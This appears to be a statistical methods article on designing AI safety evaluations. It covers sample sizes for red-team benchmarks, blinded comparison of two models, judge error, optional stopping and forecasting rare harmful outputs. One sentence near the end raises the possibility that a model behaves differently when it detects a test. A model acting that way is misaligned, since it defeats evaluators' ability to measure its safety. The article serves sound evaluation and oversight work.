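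For a typical task of this kind, access to language models raises the success rate by an estimated factor of 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio for these tasks was 0.79, so using information from the separate tasks changed the estimate from slight harm to a modest benefit.

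This is a sensible use of the data, but it depends on the effects being related across tasks. How much the models help with keeping cells alive may not predict much about how much they help with assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. A ratio is also awkward to average over tasks of such different difficulty. In the warm-up, 78% of the internet group succeeded, so no tool could have raised that rate by a factor of more than 1.28. The team added the analysis after the trial, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect, so it can suggest a modest benefit but not establish one.

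More detailed measures also favored the group with models. The team divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it. A separate statistical model of how far each person progressed gave probabilities of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. In cell culture, the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Its higher success rate in that task was not quite statistically significant among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). The second result deserves less weight because it excludes people who dropped out after randomization, and the team didn't correct for testing several tasks.

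Hong and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and its participants had only four hours of training in using them.

A study that can't add participants can guard against a wrong assumed success rate by choosing a different main outcome at the start. A graded measure of progress would have used information from everyone who attempted the tasks, including the 144 people who didn't complete all three. Its power would still have depended on how participants spread across the steps, but not on a handful of complete successes. But progress through a protocol matters less for biosecurity than producing a virus, so the planners would have had to decide in advance how much progress was enough to cause concern.

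## Comparing two AI models on red-team prompts and benchmarks

Testers who compare two AI models can often run more prompts the same day, whereas the biology trial had no practical way to add participants. But two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no published AI evaluation that has used blinded re-estimation. The closest examples set the sample size before collecting any data. *Qistas* (2026), a preregistered protocol for testing the fairness of language models, raised one part of its test from 30 to 50 pairs of prompts because 30 pairs could have revealed only flagrant one-sidedness.

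### Arms, patients and blinding

The two models correspond to the arms of a trial, and the prompts correspond to the patients. Testers either assign each prompt to one model at random, as a trial assigns patients to treatments, or give it to both models, as in a trial where each patient takes both treatments. The judge corresponds to the doctor who assesses the outcome, and the model's name corresponds to the treatment code.

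Whoever queries the models has to know which is which, but the judges and analysts don't. *Menstrual cups and cash transfer to reduce sexual and reproductive harm* (Zulaika, Kwaro and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar separation in a trial in Kenyan schools. The team keeps the schools' assignments out of the central database and merges the two only after approving the analysis plan and closing the database. Before the merge, the team used pooled baseline data to raise the number of schools from 84 to 96.

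For the two models, the same arrangement takes two files and a short script:

1. The person running the models gives every answer a random ID. The answers go into one file, and the model names go into a second file that judges and analysts can't open.
2. The script shuffles the answers and removes model names from the text. A human judge sees one answer at a time, never the two models' answers side by side.
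3. At the scheduled look, the script matches verdicts to models internally and prints only totals: the number of judged prompts, the number on which both models failed, and the number on which exactly one failed.
4. The script logs every run and refuses requests for subsets. Someone who can ask for totals before and after a single prompt, and can read the answers, can work out which model failed.

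Answer length and a published failure rate for the old model can still give the arms away.

### How much power current benchmarks have

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July preprint from APIsec Research Labs, suggests that many safety benchmarks are too small to compare models with rare failures. Kaur calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Power ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per arm, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

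The figure for 2,100 prompts is easy to check. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times0.99+0.005\times0.995}{2100}}=0.00266$$

The true difference of 0.005 is 1.88 standard errors. A one-sided test requires an observed difference above 1.645 standard errors. The observed difference is normally distributed around 1.88 standard errors, so the test has about 59% power. A two-sided test requires 1.96, which lowers the power to about 47%.

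Both ends of Kaur's range come from tests that don't try to provoke harmful output. The 250 prompts are the safe questions in XSTest, which measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and the 2,100 are multiple-choice questions from SafetyBench. Kaur acknowledges both points and calls the shared scale a deliberate simplification. The more relevant figures are 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts) and 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts). At a failure rate of 8%, half the suites have enough power. Kaur assumes the failure rates because developers publish few usable estimates, and a planner relying on the same thin evidence could easily assume the wrong rate.

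The calculation also assumes that the models answered different prompts. In practice both models usually answer the same ones, which can reduce the number needed. If the models' results differed on only 0.6% of prompts, the one-sided requirement would fall from 3,679 to about 1,480, which is still nearly three times the length of AdvBench.

### When both models answer the same prompts

Prompts on which both models fail, or neither does, carry no information about which model is safer. Only the *discordant pairs* do, the prompts on which one model fails and the other doesn't. The nuisance parameter is now their share of all prompts, $\psi$. For a planned difference $\Delta$ between the failure rates, the required number of prompts is

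$$n=\frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\psi-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

This is Connor's 1987 formula for McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. The table assumes true failure rates of 2% and 1%, 80% power and a two-sided significance level of 5%.

| Discordant share | Only the old model fails | Only the new model fails | Prompts needed | Expected discordant pairs |
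|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.96% (failures independent) | 1.98% | 0.98% | 2,320 | 69 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1,570 | 31 |
| 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 940 | 11 |

Both models answer every prompt, so 940 prompts produce 1,880 answers. An exact calculation gives about 79% power, which suggests that the formula's normal approximation is adequate even with only eleven discordant pairs.

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that nine tenths of the new model's failures occur on prompts that the old model also fails. This is plausible for a light revision of the same model, but much less plausible for a model from another developer or one that fixes old weaknesses but introduces new ones. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that, across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the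 paired one, with the middle half between 1.60 and 2.75. Those comparisons measured accuracy, where errors are common, so the reduction may differ when failures are rare.

Planners can't easily guess the discordant share from how hard a benchmark is. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions. To show that a compressed model's accuracy is within 2 points of the original's, a study needs 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad exam, at its typical discordant share, but only 749 on GPQA, which is harder. The number also varies widely within a single benchmark. For GSM8K, a set of math problems, it is 619 at the lower quartile of the discordant share and 3,068 at the upper quartile, so a planner who guesses the share could get the sample size wrong by a factor of five.

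Two models with similar scores can still disagree often. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other but disagreed on 17.7% of the questions. The disagreements favored each version almost equally, so they mostly canceled out in the scores.

This is why a smaller gain can be better supported than a larger one from a test of the same length. For example, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, treats a 3.0-point gain from one technique as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another because the first technique changed far fewer answers.

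Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that can halve the required sample. Some planners multiply the per-arm size for independent samples by one minus the correlation between the models' results. This works only if the per-arm size includes the variance of both arms. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028 questions, based on a starting figure of about 1,470 per arm. A planner who starts from 736 has left out one arm's variance.

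### Counting discordant pairs without the labels

Testers can count discordant pairs without learning which model failed. Suppose both models have answered 600 prompts, and the script reports that both failed on 5 and exactly one failed on 8. That makes 18 failures in 1,200 answers, a pooled rate of 1.5%. If the testers keep the assumption that one model fails half as often as the other, the models' rates are 2% and 1%, and $\Delta$ is 1 percentage point. The discordant share is 8 in 600, or 1.33%. The formula gives about 1,040 prompts, less than half the 2,320 they would need if the models' failures were independent.

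The final test remains exact, for the same reason as with a pooled count of failures. If the two models have the same failure rate, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin, and the decision to run more prompts depends only on the number of tosses. The testers add up the discordant pairs from both stages and apply the *sign test*, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. They don't need to separate the stages as they do with Fisher's test, because the probability for each toss is one half in both stages.

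If the study ends with 12 discordant pairs and the old model accounts for 11 of them, the sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.006. This test is the exact form of McNemar's test. *SafeStart* (2026) uses it to test whether models become less safe when an operator saves computing power by activating fewer of their internal "experts". The testers should name the exact test in the protocol, because the approximate version can lead to a different conclusion. In a comparison of two models on 10,042 questions, Kotawala reports a p-value of 0.049 from the approximate test and 0.054 from the exact one.

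As with the pooled rate, this argument doesn't cover non-inferiority tests, because the coin isn't fair when the new model is worse by exactly the margin.

Two groups of medical statisticians have worked out similar methods for studies that give every patient two diagnostic tests. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the required size was 186 patients if the two tests' results overlapped as much as possible and 598 if they overlapped as little as possible. After 187 patients, the team checked the overlap, found it was large, and re-estimated the required size at 275. In 100,000 simulated studies per setting, the comparison's false-positive rate stayed at 5%. But the re-estimate uses the two kinds of discordant pair separately, so someone has to see which test gave which result.

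Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, use only the total number of discordant pairs, which keeps the interim look blinded. Power in their simulated studies was close to the 80% target. The simulations are weaker evidence about false positives, because a new test had to beat the old one on two measures at once, each at a 5% level. This should happen by chance in only 0.25% of studies, or about 25 of the 10,000 in each scenario, so the coin argument is a better reason to trust the method.

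Both groups recommend taking the interim look when the study reaches the smallest size it could possibly need, so that the look never comes too late. This advice doesn't suit rare failures. For the planned rates of 8% and 4%, the smallest possible size is about 194 prompts. At true rates of 2% and 1%, those prompts would produce about 6 failures from both models together, too few for a useful estimate. The testers should instead wait for a minimum number of discordant pairs. Even with the 8 discordant pairs in the example, the discordant share could be anywhere between about 0.6% and 2.6%. With the difference held at 1 percentage point, the required size would be between about 780 and 2,060 prompts.

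The lower end is 780 because the models must disagree on at least 1% of prompts if their failure rates differ by 1 point. The discordant count therefore limits how large the effect can be, while the pooled failure rate doesn't. If the models disagreed on 5 of 600 prompts, their observed rates could differ by at most 0.83 points. The formula would then give a sample size that is too small or invalid. McCray and colleagues show that a naive calculation in their example could have given a size of −22. The testers should run more prompts before recalculating.

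Running prompts until a fixed number of discordant pairs has accumulated can take far more prompts than necessary, because the number of pairs needed depends on how they split between the two models. By the calculation in *Qistas*, about 30 pairs would be enough to detect a three-to-one split. The split in turn depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If the failure rate halves from 2% to 1%, the split is two-to-one when failures are independent and eleven-to-one in the last row of the table. The target for independent failures is 72 pairs, which would take 6,000 prompts to reach at that row's discordant share of 1.2%, although 940 prompts would be enough.

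### Several answers per prompt

Language models usually give different answers when asked the same question again, so testers often collect several answers to each prompt. These are not independent observations. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once is more likely to get another. If $m$ is the number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the number of answers has to rise by the *design effect*:

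$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

A report that ignores this can be impossible to interpret. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. Four of the 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

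Testers can estimate the correlation blind. Suppose each model answers 600 prompts twice, which gives 1,200 pairs of answers. The script reports that 24 pairs contain one harmful answer and 6 contain two. That is 36 failures in 2,400 answers, a rate $p$ of 1.5%. If the answers were independent, the share of pairs with exactly one harmful answer would be $2p(1-p)$, or 2.96%. The observed share $d$ is 2.0%, so

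$$\hat\rho=1-\frac{d}{2p(1-p)}=1-\frac{0.020}{0.0296}\approx0.32$$

Mixing the two models barely changes this calculation, because a 1-point difference adds only about 0.002 to the correlation. The table shows the consequences for a study that needs 2,320 independent answers per model and gives each model its own prompts.

| Answers per prompt | Design effect | Prompts per model | Answers per model |
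|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,320 | 2,320 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 1,060 | 5,290 |
| 20 | 7.08 | 820 | 16,430 |

As the number of answers per prompt grows, the number of prompts needed falls toward a minimum of 2,320 × 0.32, or about 740. Repeated answers are worth collecting only if prompts are scarce or expensive.

When both models answer each prompt several times, the script can calculate each model's share of harmful answers to each prompt, square the difference between the two shares, and average the squares over all prompts. This average replaces $\psi$ in the formula, and it equals the discordant share when each model answers each prompt only once. Because squaring removes the sign, the average doesn't show which model did better. The final test compares the models prompt by prompt, so that ten answers to one prompt don't count as ten prompts.

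Medicine has a precedent for estimating the correlation midway. A British trial of help with treatment decisions for back pain had to randomize physiotherapists instead of patients, so patients of the same physiotherapist formed a cluster. According to a published *Correction* to the protocol, the team provisionally assumed a correlation of 0.05, found a value near zero in the pooled data, and replaced 0.05 with 0.01. The trial's report, *Primum non nocere*, gives the revised size as 158 patients. With a correlation of 0.05, the same calculation would have given about 200.

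The look included only 41 patients in 14 clusters. The standard error of a correlation estimated from so few is roughly 0.16, so the data couldn't distinguish 0.01 from 0.05. The two-model estimate is uncertain too, because it depends on six pairs with two harmful answers.

The protocol also has to say whether the event is a harmful answer or a prompt that produces at least one. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rises as each prompt is answered more times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each question once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. The ranking of two models also changed once each had answered every question 1,000 times. Changing the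 number of answers per prompt midway through a study therefore changes its outcome measure, unless the study counts individual answers.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Re-estimation takes the judge's verdicts as given, but with rare failures most of them may be wrong. Suppose the true pooled failure rate is 0.5%. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers, a figure called its *sensitivity*, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It then flags

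$$0.005\times0.90+0.995\times0.01=0.0145$$

This is 1.45%, the same rate the testers observed in the pilot, with 8 failures in 552 answers. On average, only two or three of those 8 would be real failures.

The damage is worse than a wrong baseline. If the new model halves the failure rate, from 0.67% to 0.33%, the judge flags 1.59% of the old model's answers and 1.30% of the new one's. The false alarms are nearly the same for both models, so a true ratio of 0.5 looks like a ratio of 0.81. The testers can respond in different ways:

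| How the testers treat flags | Prompts per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Count every flag as a failure and ignore judge error | 2,400 (true power 14%) |
| Count every flag but plan for the judge's errors | 25,400 |
| Count a flag only if a human reviewer confirms it | 7,810 |
| Use a perfect judge | 7,030 |

If people confirm the flags, the comparison needs less than a third as many prompts as the second approach. The review takes little work, since 7,810 prompts per arm would produce only about 226 flags. Failures that the judge misses raise the required sample size by about a tenth, provided the judge misses the same share for both models.

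The testers should audit the judge before they recalculate the size. They take every flagged answer and a random sample of unflagged ones, mix them, remove the verdicts and model names, and give them to human reviewers. If $q$ is the share of answers flagged, $v$ the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and $u$ the share of unflagged answers that are harmful, the corrected pooled rate is

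$$\hat p=q\,v+(1-q)\,u$$

Suppose the judge flags 35 of 2,400 answers, and the reviewers confirm 11. They also check 500 unflagged answers and find no harm. The confirmed failures alone give a rate of 0.46% and a sample size of about 7,640 per arm. But the check of 500 can't rule out that 0.6% of unflagged answers are harmful, which would more than double the rate. Ruling out even 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews.

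It is often less work to run the judge on answers known to be harmful and count how many it flags. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from a small set of labeled answers, and uses both to adjust the failure-rate threshold for passing a model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compares several ways to combine a small human-labeled set with a large machine-labeled one. Estimates from labeled answers hold for a new study only if those answers resemble the ones the study will produce, because a judge that catches crude instructions for violence may miss harmful answers that are polite and technical.

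A blinded audit can't show whether the judge treats the two models differently. Suppose both models fail on 0.5% of prompts, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the old model's harmless answers and 1.5% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model discusses dangers before refusing. A larger sample then makes a wrong conclusion more likely. The chance of wrongly declaring the new model less safe is 27% with 2,400 prompts per arm and 99% with 25,400.

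*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found different false-alarm rates in different arms of an evaluation. Its audit covered only 48 responses per arm and used another language model as the reference, and the paper presents it as an example, not a proper test of whether the rates differ. Someone outside the test team should therefore compare the judge's errors by model, either during the study, without reporting the direction of any difference, or after the final count. Having people confirm every flag removes the false alarms, but the judge may still miss more failures from one model than from the other.

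The testers also have to settle the judge's instructions before the first look. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with 12 versions of its instructions. The harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and much of the variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their meaning. Scoring rules can matter as much outside safety. In one of Singh's tests, changing how a program extracted the final answer from the same text moved a model's math score from 23% to 57%. If testers change the judge at the interim look, they need to judge all the earlier answers again.

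### Benchmarks of fixed length

Re-estimation works only if the testers can get more prompts, but a published benchmark has a fixed number. StrongREJECT, for example, has 313 questions. If the old model fails on 2% of them and the new model never fails, the expected number of discordant pairs is about 6. The sign test needs at least 6 in the same direction to reach significance, so even a perfect new model would have only a 60% chance of a significant result, and a model that halved the failure rate would have very little chance of one.

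Even a long benchmark may not distinguish two models. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Of the nine gaps between neighboring models, four were too small to detect with 80% power using that many questions, and six were too small after allowing for correlation among questions on the same subject.

Collecting more answers to each prompt helps only up to a limit. With 520 prompts and a correlation of 0.32, the effective number of independent answers per model can't exceed 520 / 0.32, or about 1,625, which is below the 2,320 the testers need. With a correlation of 0.2, they could reach 2,320, but they would need 33 answers per prompt, or about 17,000 per model. Comparing the models prompt by prompt lowers the requirement if both tend to fail on the same prompts.

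These limits apply when the testers want to draw conclusions about other prompts of the same kind. If they only want to know which model does better on these 520 prompts, the variation between prompts no longer matters, and collecting more answers will eventually show which one does. But that conclusion is very narrow, because it may not hold even for paraphrases of the same prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

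Writing new prompts is better, but variants of the old ones add less information than the same number of independent prompts would. Ten paraphrases of one request form a cluster, just like ten answers to one prompt. If results within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 1,000 such prompts give about as much information as 526 independent ones.

Clustering also makes a study harder to plan. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used earlier results to predict how precise a new evaluation would be. On a set of coding tasks, when 40 tasks came from eight sources, nine out of ten predictions were between 1% too low and 3% too high, but when all 40 came from one source, the range widened to between 9% too low and 42% too high. In its math test, errors ranged from −38% to +20% with a pilot of 6 questions and stayed between −12% and +16% with pilots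 of 15 to 24 questions.

Adding prompts of another kind is a bad way to enlarge a benchmark, because it can hide real differences between the models. Suppose the old model fails on 2% of the original prompts and the new one on 1%. The testers then double the set with prompts from another benchmark, on which the old model fails 2% of the time and the new one 3%. Both models now fail on 2% overall, so the testers would find no difference, even though the models differ on each half. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind. After extra training on math problems, a Llama model was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on part of BeaverTails.

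An average over different kinds of harm also depends on how many prompts of each kind the testers include. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplied one model's failure rates by how often each kind of request appears in real conversations. The model's failure rate was about four times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but its failures on sexual content were estimated to be more than 400 times as frequent in real use.

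If the original prompts run out, the testers can add another set, provided they decide how much each set will count toward the overall result before they see any comparison. They should estimate the discordant share separately for each set, because the pilot estimate applies only to the prompts in the pilot. They should also report each set's results separately.

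## Measuring one model's unknown rate of harmful output

Many safety decisions concern a single model. For example, a developer may have promised to release a model only if it fails on fewer than 1% of a certain kind of prompt, regardless of how often its predecessor failed. The planner still has to guess the failure rate to choose a sample size, but blinded re-estimation can't correct a bad guess.

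### Why the blinded method fails with one model

Blinded re-estimation relies on the total number of failures, which contains no information about how they split between two equally safe models. With only one model, the testers would recalculate the sample size from the same count that they compare with the limit. Extending the test because of that count would mean extending it because of the result, which statisticians call *optional stopping*.

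To certify a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the testers need a rule that a model failing on exactly 1% of prompts would pass at most 5% of the time. The simplest rule allows no failures. The chance of no failure in $n$ prompts is $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at 299 prompts. If the rule allows up to $c$ failures, $n$ has to satisfy

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{\,n-k}\le 0.05$$

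This gives 473 prompts for one failure and 628 for two.

| Plan | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 299 prompts | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| At most one in 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| At most two in 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

Each plan is valid if the testers choose it beforehand and keep to it. But a model that fails on only 0.1% of prompts, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 prompts (see the last column). A developer who sees one failure will therefore be tempted to continue to 473 prompts.

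Suppose a tester moves to the next plan whenever the model fails the current one. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% passes the first plan 5.0% of the time. Another 2.6% of the time, it produces one harmful output in the first 299 prompts and none in the next 174, so it passes at 473. It passes at 628 prompts another 1.8% of the time. Its total chance of passing is therefore about 9%, not 5%. If the tester also tries 773 prompts with three harmful outputs allowed and 913 with four, the chance rises to about 12%. A tester who keeps extending the test without limit is certain to pass the model eventually, though this might take an enormous number of prompts.

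Checking more often makes this worse. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) studies how often an updated model changes decisions that its developers meant to leave alone. It tests that rate against a fixed threshold, so the statistics are the same as for a failure rate. In the paper's simulations, a tester recalculated an ordinary 95% upper confidence limit after every five observations and passed the update as soon as the limit fell below 2%. The tester passed 33% of updates whose true rate was exactly 2%.

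Some proposals for saving computing power have a similar weakness. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests that testers can stop sampling once the estimated failure rate stabilizes, which happened after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. But if a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, 50 answers will contain no failures about 60% of the time, and the estimate will be stable at zero. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) addresses this risk with software that requires a much narrower interval before stopping when the estimated rate is below 1%. This delays the decision but doesn't by itself guarantee a 5% error rate.

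### Stopping rules that remain valid

The testers can keep the three stages if they make each one stricter in advance. For example, they could pass the model if it has no failures in 370 prompts, at most one in 555, or at most two in 710. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes this plan just under 5% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.1% passes 97% of the time, the same as with the single plan of 628 prompts, but the test takes about 440 prompts on average.

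The testers could instead fix the number of failures and let the number of prompts vary. For example, they could run prompts until the third failure and pass the model if that failure comes after prompt 628. This is the same test as "at most two in 628", so if they only need a verdict, they can stop at 628. Waiting for more failures is worthwhile when they also want an estimate. With a target of ten failures, the estimate's relative error is roughly 30% whatever the true rate is, and the model passes if the tenth failure comes after about 1,570 prompts. If it comes at prompt 2,000, the estimated rate is 0.45% and the 95% upper limit is about 0.78%. The safest models need the most prompts, since ten failures take 10,000 prompts on average at a rate of 0.1%.

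Testers who don't want to commit to a schedule can use a confidence sequence, whose upper limit remains valid however often they check it. Usama and Qadir use one that adapts to any failure rate. For a 1% limit, it requires 984 prompts with no failure, more than three times as many as the fixed plan. Much of the increase comes from covering every possible limit at once. If the testers declare the 1% limit in advance, they can use a one-sided sequential test from the same paper, which multiplies together the evidence from each prompt against a rate of 1% or more. This test requires only 345 prompts with no failure.

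| Procedure | Prompts needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single plan, chosen in advance | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Three stages, fixed in advance | 370 | 555 | 710 |
| One-sided sequential test | 345 | 770 | 970 |
| Confidence sequence | 984 | 1,262 | 1,498 |

The first row contains three separate plans, and the testers have to pick one. In the other rows, they can move from left to right as failures occur. The sequential test is a good choice for a model that developers expect to rarely produce harmful output, because it needs only 15% more prompts than the strictest fixed plan and a single failure doesn't end the test. The three-stage plan needs fewer prompts after a failure but doesn't let testers continue after the third.

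Not every confidence sequence suits rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the following margin to the observed rate, where $\delta$ is the permitted error probability:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\left(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

The margin depends only on the number of samples, so it is no smaller for rare events, even though their variance is small. At $\delta=0.05$, certifying a rate below 1% would take about 32,300 samples even if none of them failed.

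The last option is a separate pilot. The testers might run 300 prompts, find one failure, and decide that the plan with 628 prompts gives the model a fair chance of passing. They then discard the pilot and run 628 new prompts, for a total of 928. Because the pilot influenced only the choice of plan, a model with a harmful output rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing whichever plan they chose. Keeping the pilot in the final analysis, as the two-model study could, would reintroduce optional stopping here.

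The testers must label a run as a pilot before they start it. If they run the 299-prompt test, see a failure, relabel the attempt as a pilot and start again, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a nearly 10% chance of passing in one of the two attempts. After an unsuccessful first attempt, the testers should instead report the upper limit that the data support, which for one failure in 299 prompts is about 1.6% at 95% confidence.

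Developers often change the model after a failure, and then they need new evidence for the new version. If they test ten versions that all fail on exactly 1% of prompts, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Usama and Qadir handle this by dividing the permitted error among the candidates. With four candidates, each would need 437 clean prompts to pass instead of 299.

A developer who fixes each failure as it appears may care less about the overall rate than about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit for the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid when testers check the results repeatedly. The calculation counts only failures that differ in kind from all earlier ones, so repetitions of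 a known kind of failure don't raise the limit. In its basic form, the method assumes that testers draw tasks independently from the same distribution as real use, and that they can tell whether two failures are of the same kind.

### What a clean result can show

The number of prompts needed in a clean test is inversely proportional to the rate that the testers want to exclude, so excluding 0.1% takes ten times as many prompts as excluding 1%. Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's opinion of a model.

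The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the failure rate is $p$, and that it is half of $p$. A harmless answer is slightly more likely under the lower rate. After $n$ harmless answers and no failures, the odds in favor of the higher rate are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n\approx e^{-np/2}$$

Suppose someone thinks that rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely. A clean run of 520 prompts, the length of AdvBench, multiplies the odds by 0.77. The probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. Kaur gives the number of clean prompts needed to reach different standards:

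| Rate to argue against | Exclude it with 95% confidence | Shift the odds by a factor of 2 | Shift the odds by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

A factor of 100 is appropriate if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both hypotheses seem equally likely at the start. Existing benchmarks can meet that standard for a rate of 1%. But with 100,000 prompts, Kaur's example of the largest feasible test, finding no harmful outputs shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A developer worried about a failure that rare needs another kind of evidence.

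That boundary depends on comparing the model with one that fails half as often. If the comparison is with a model that never fails, a test with no failures is more informative, and the boundary falls to about 0.7 in 100,000. The difference is too small to change the conclusion, because under any reasonable comparison some catastrophic failures are too rare to test for.

By the same comparison, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate would usually have failed more often. But if the two rates being compared are 0.05% and 0.1%, one failure is evidence for the higher rate, by a factor of about 1.5. Whether a single failure suggests a lower or higher rate therefore depends on which rates were plausible beforehand.

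Kaur's calculations assume that the prompts are approximately independent trials. Paraphrases of the same request are correlated, which makes a clean result more likely at any given failure rate. For groups of ten paraphrases with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect of 1.9 would raise the required number of prompts from 299 to about 570. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for a clean result and recommends modeling the groups directly. A beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own failure probability, requires about 430 prompts.

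Dependence is even stronger when a human expert tries to break a model and chooses each prompt in response to the last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. That one trial can still be strong evidence. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to shift the odds as much for a rate of 0.1%. These percentages are illustrative, and testers can measure the 90% only by running the campaign against a model already known to be unsafe. If the target model behaves differently when it detects a test, the campaign is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

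### Estimating rates too low to count

Researchers can learn about rare failures without waiting for them by estimating each prompt's probability of getting a harmful answer. A prompt that usually gets a harmless answer might get a harmful one once in 1,000 attempts, or once in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this probability the prompt's *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

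Jones and colleagues transform each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. According to extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, the score of the worst prompt rises by about the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, for many kinds of distribution. They fit a straight line through the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability $p$ of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 1,000. Between these two levels, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts, each lowering it by the same proportion, bring it to 5.2 and then 3.9. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time, a much higher rate than that of any prompt in the test.

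Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 240. It was also too optimistic 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

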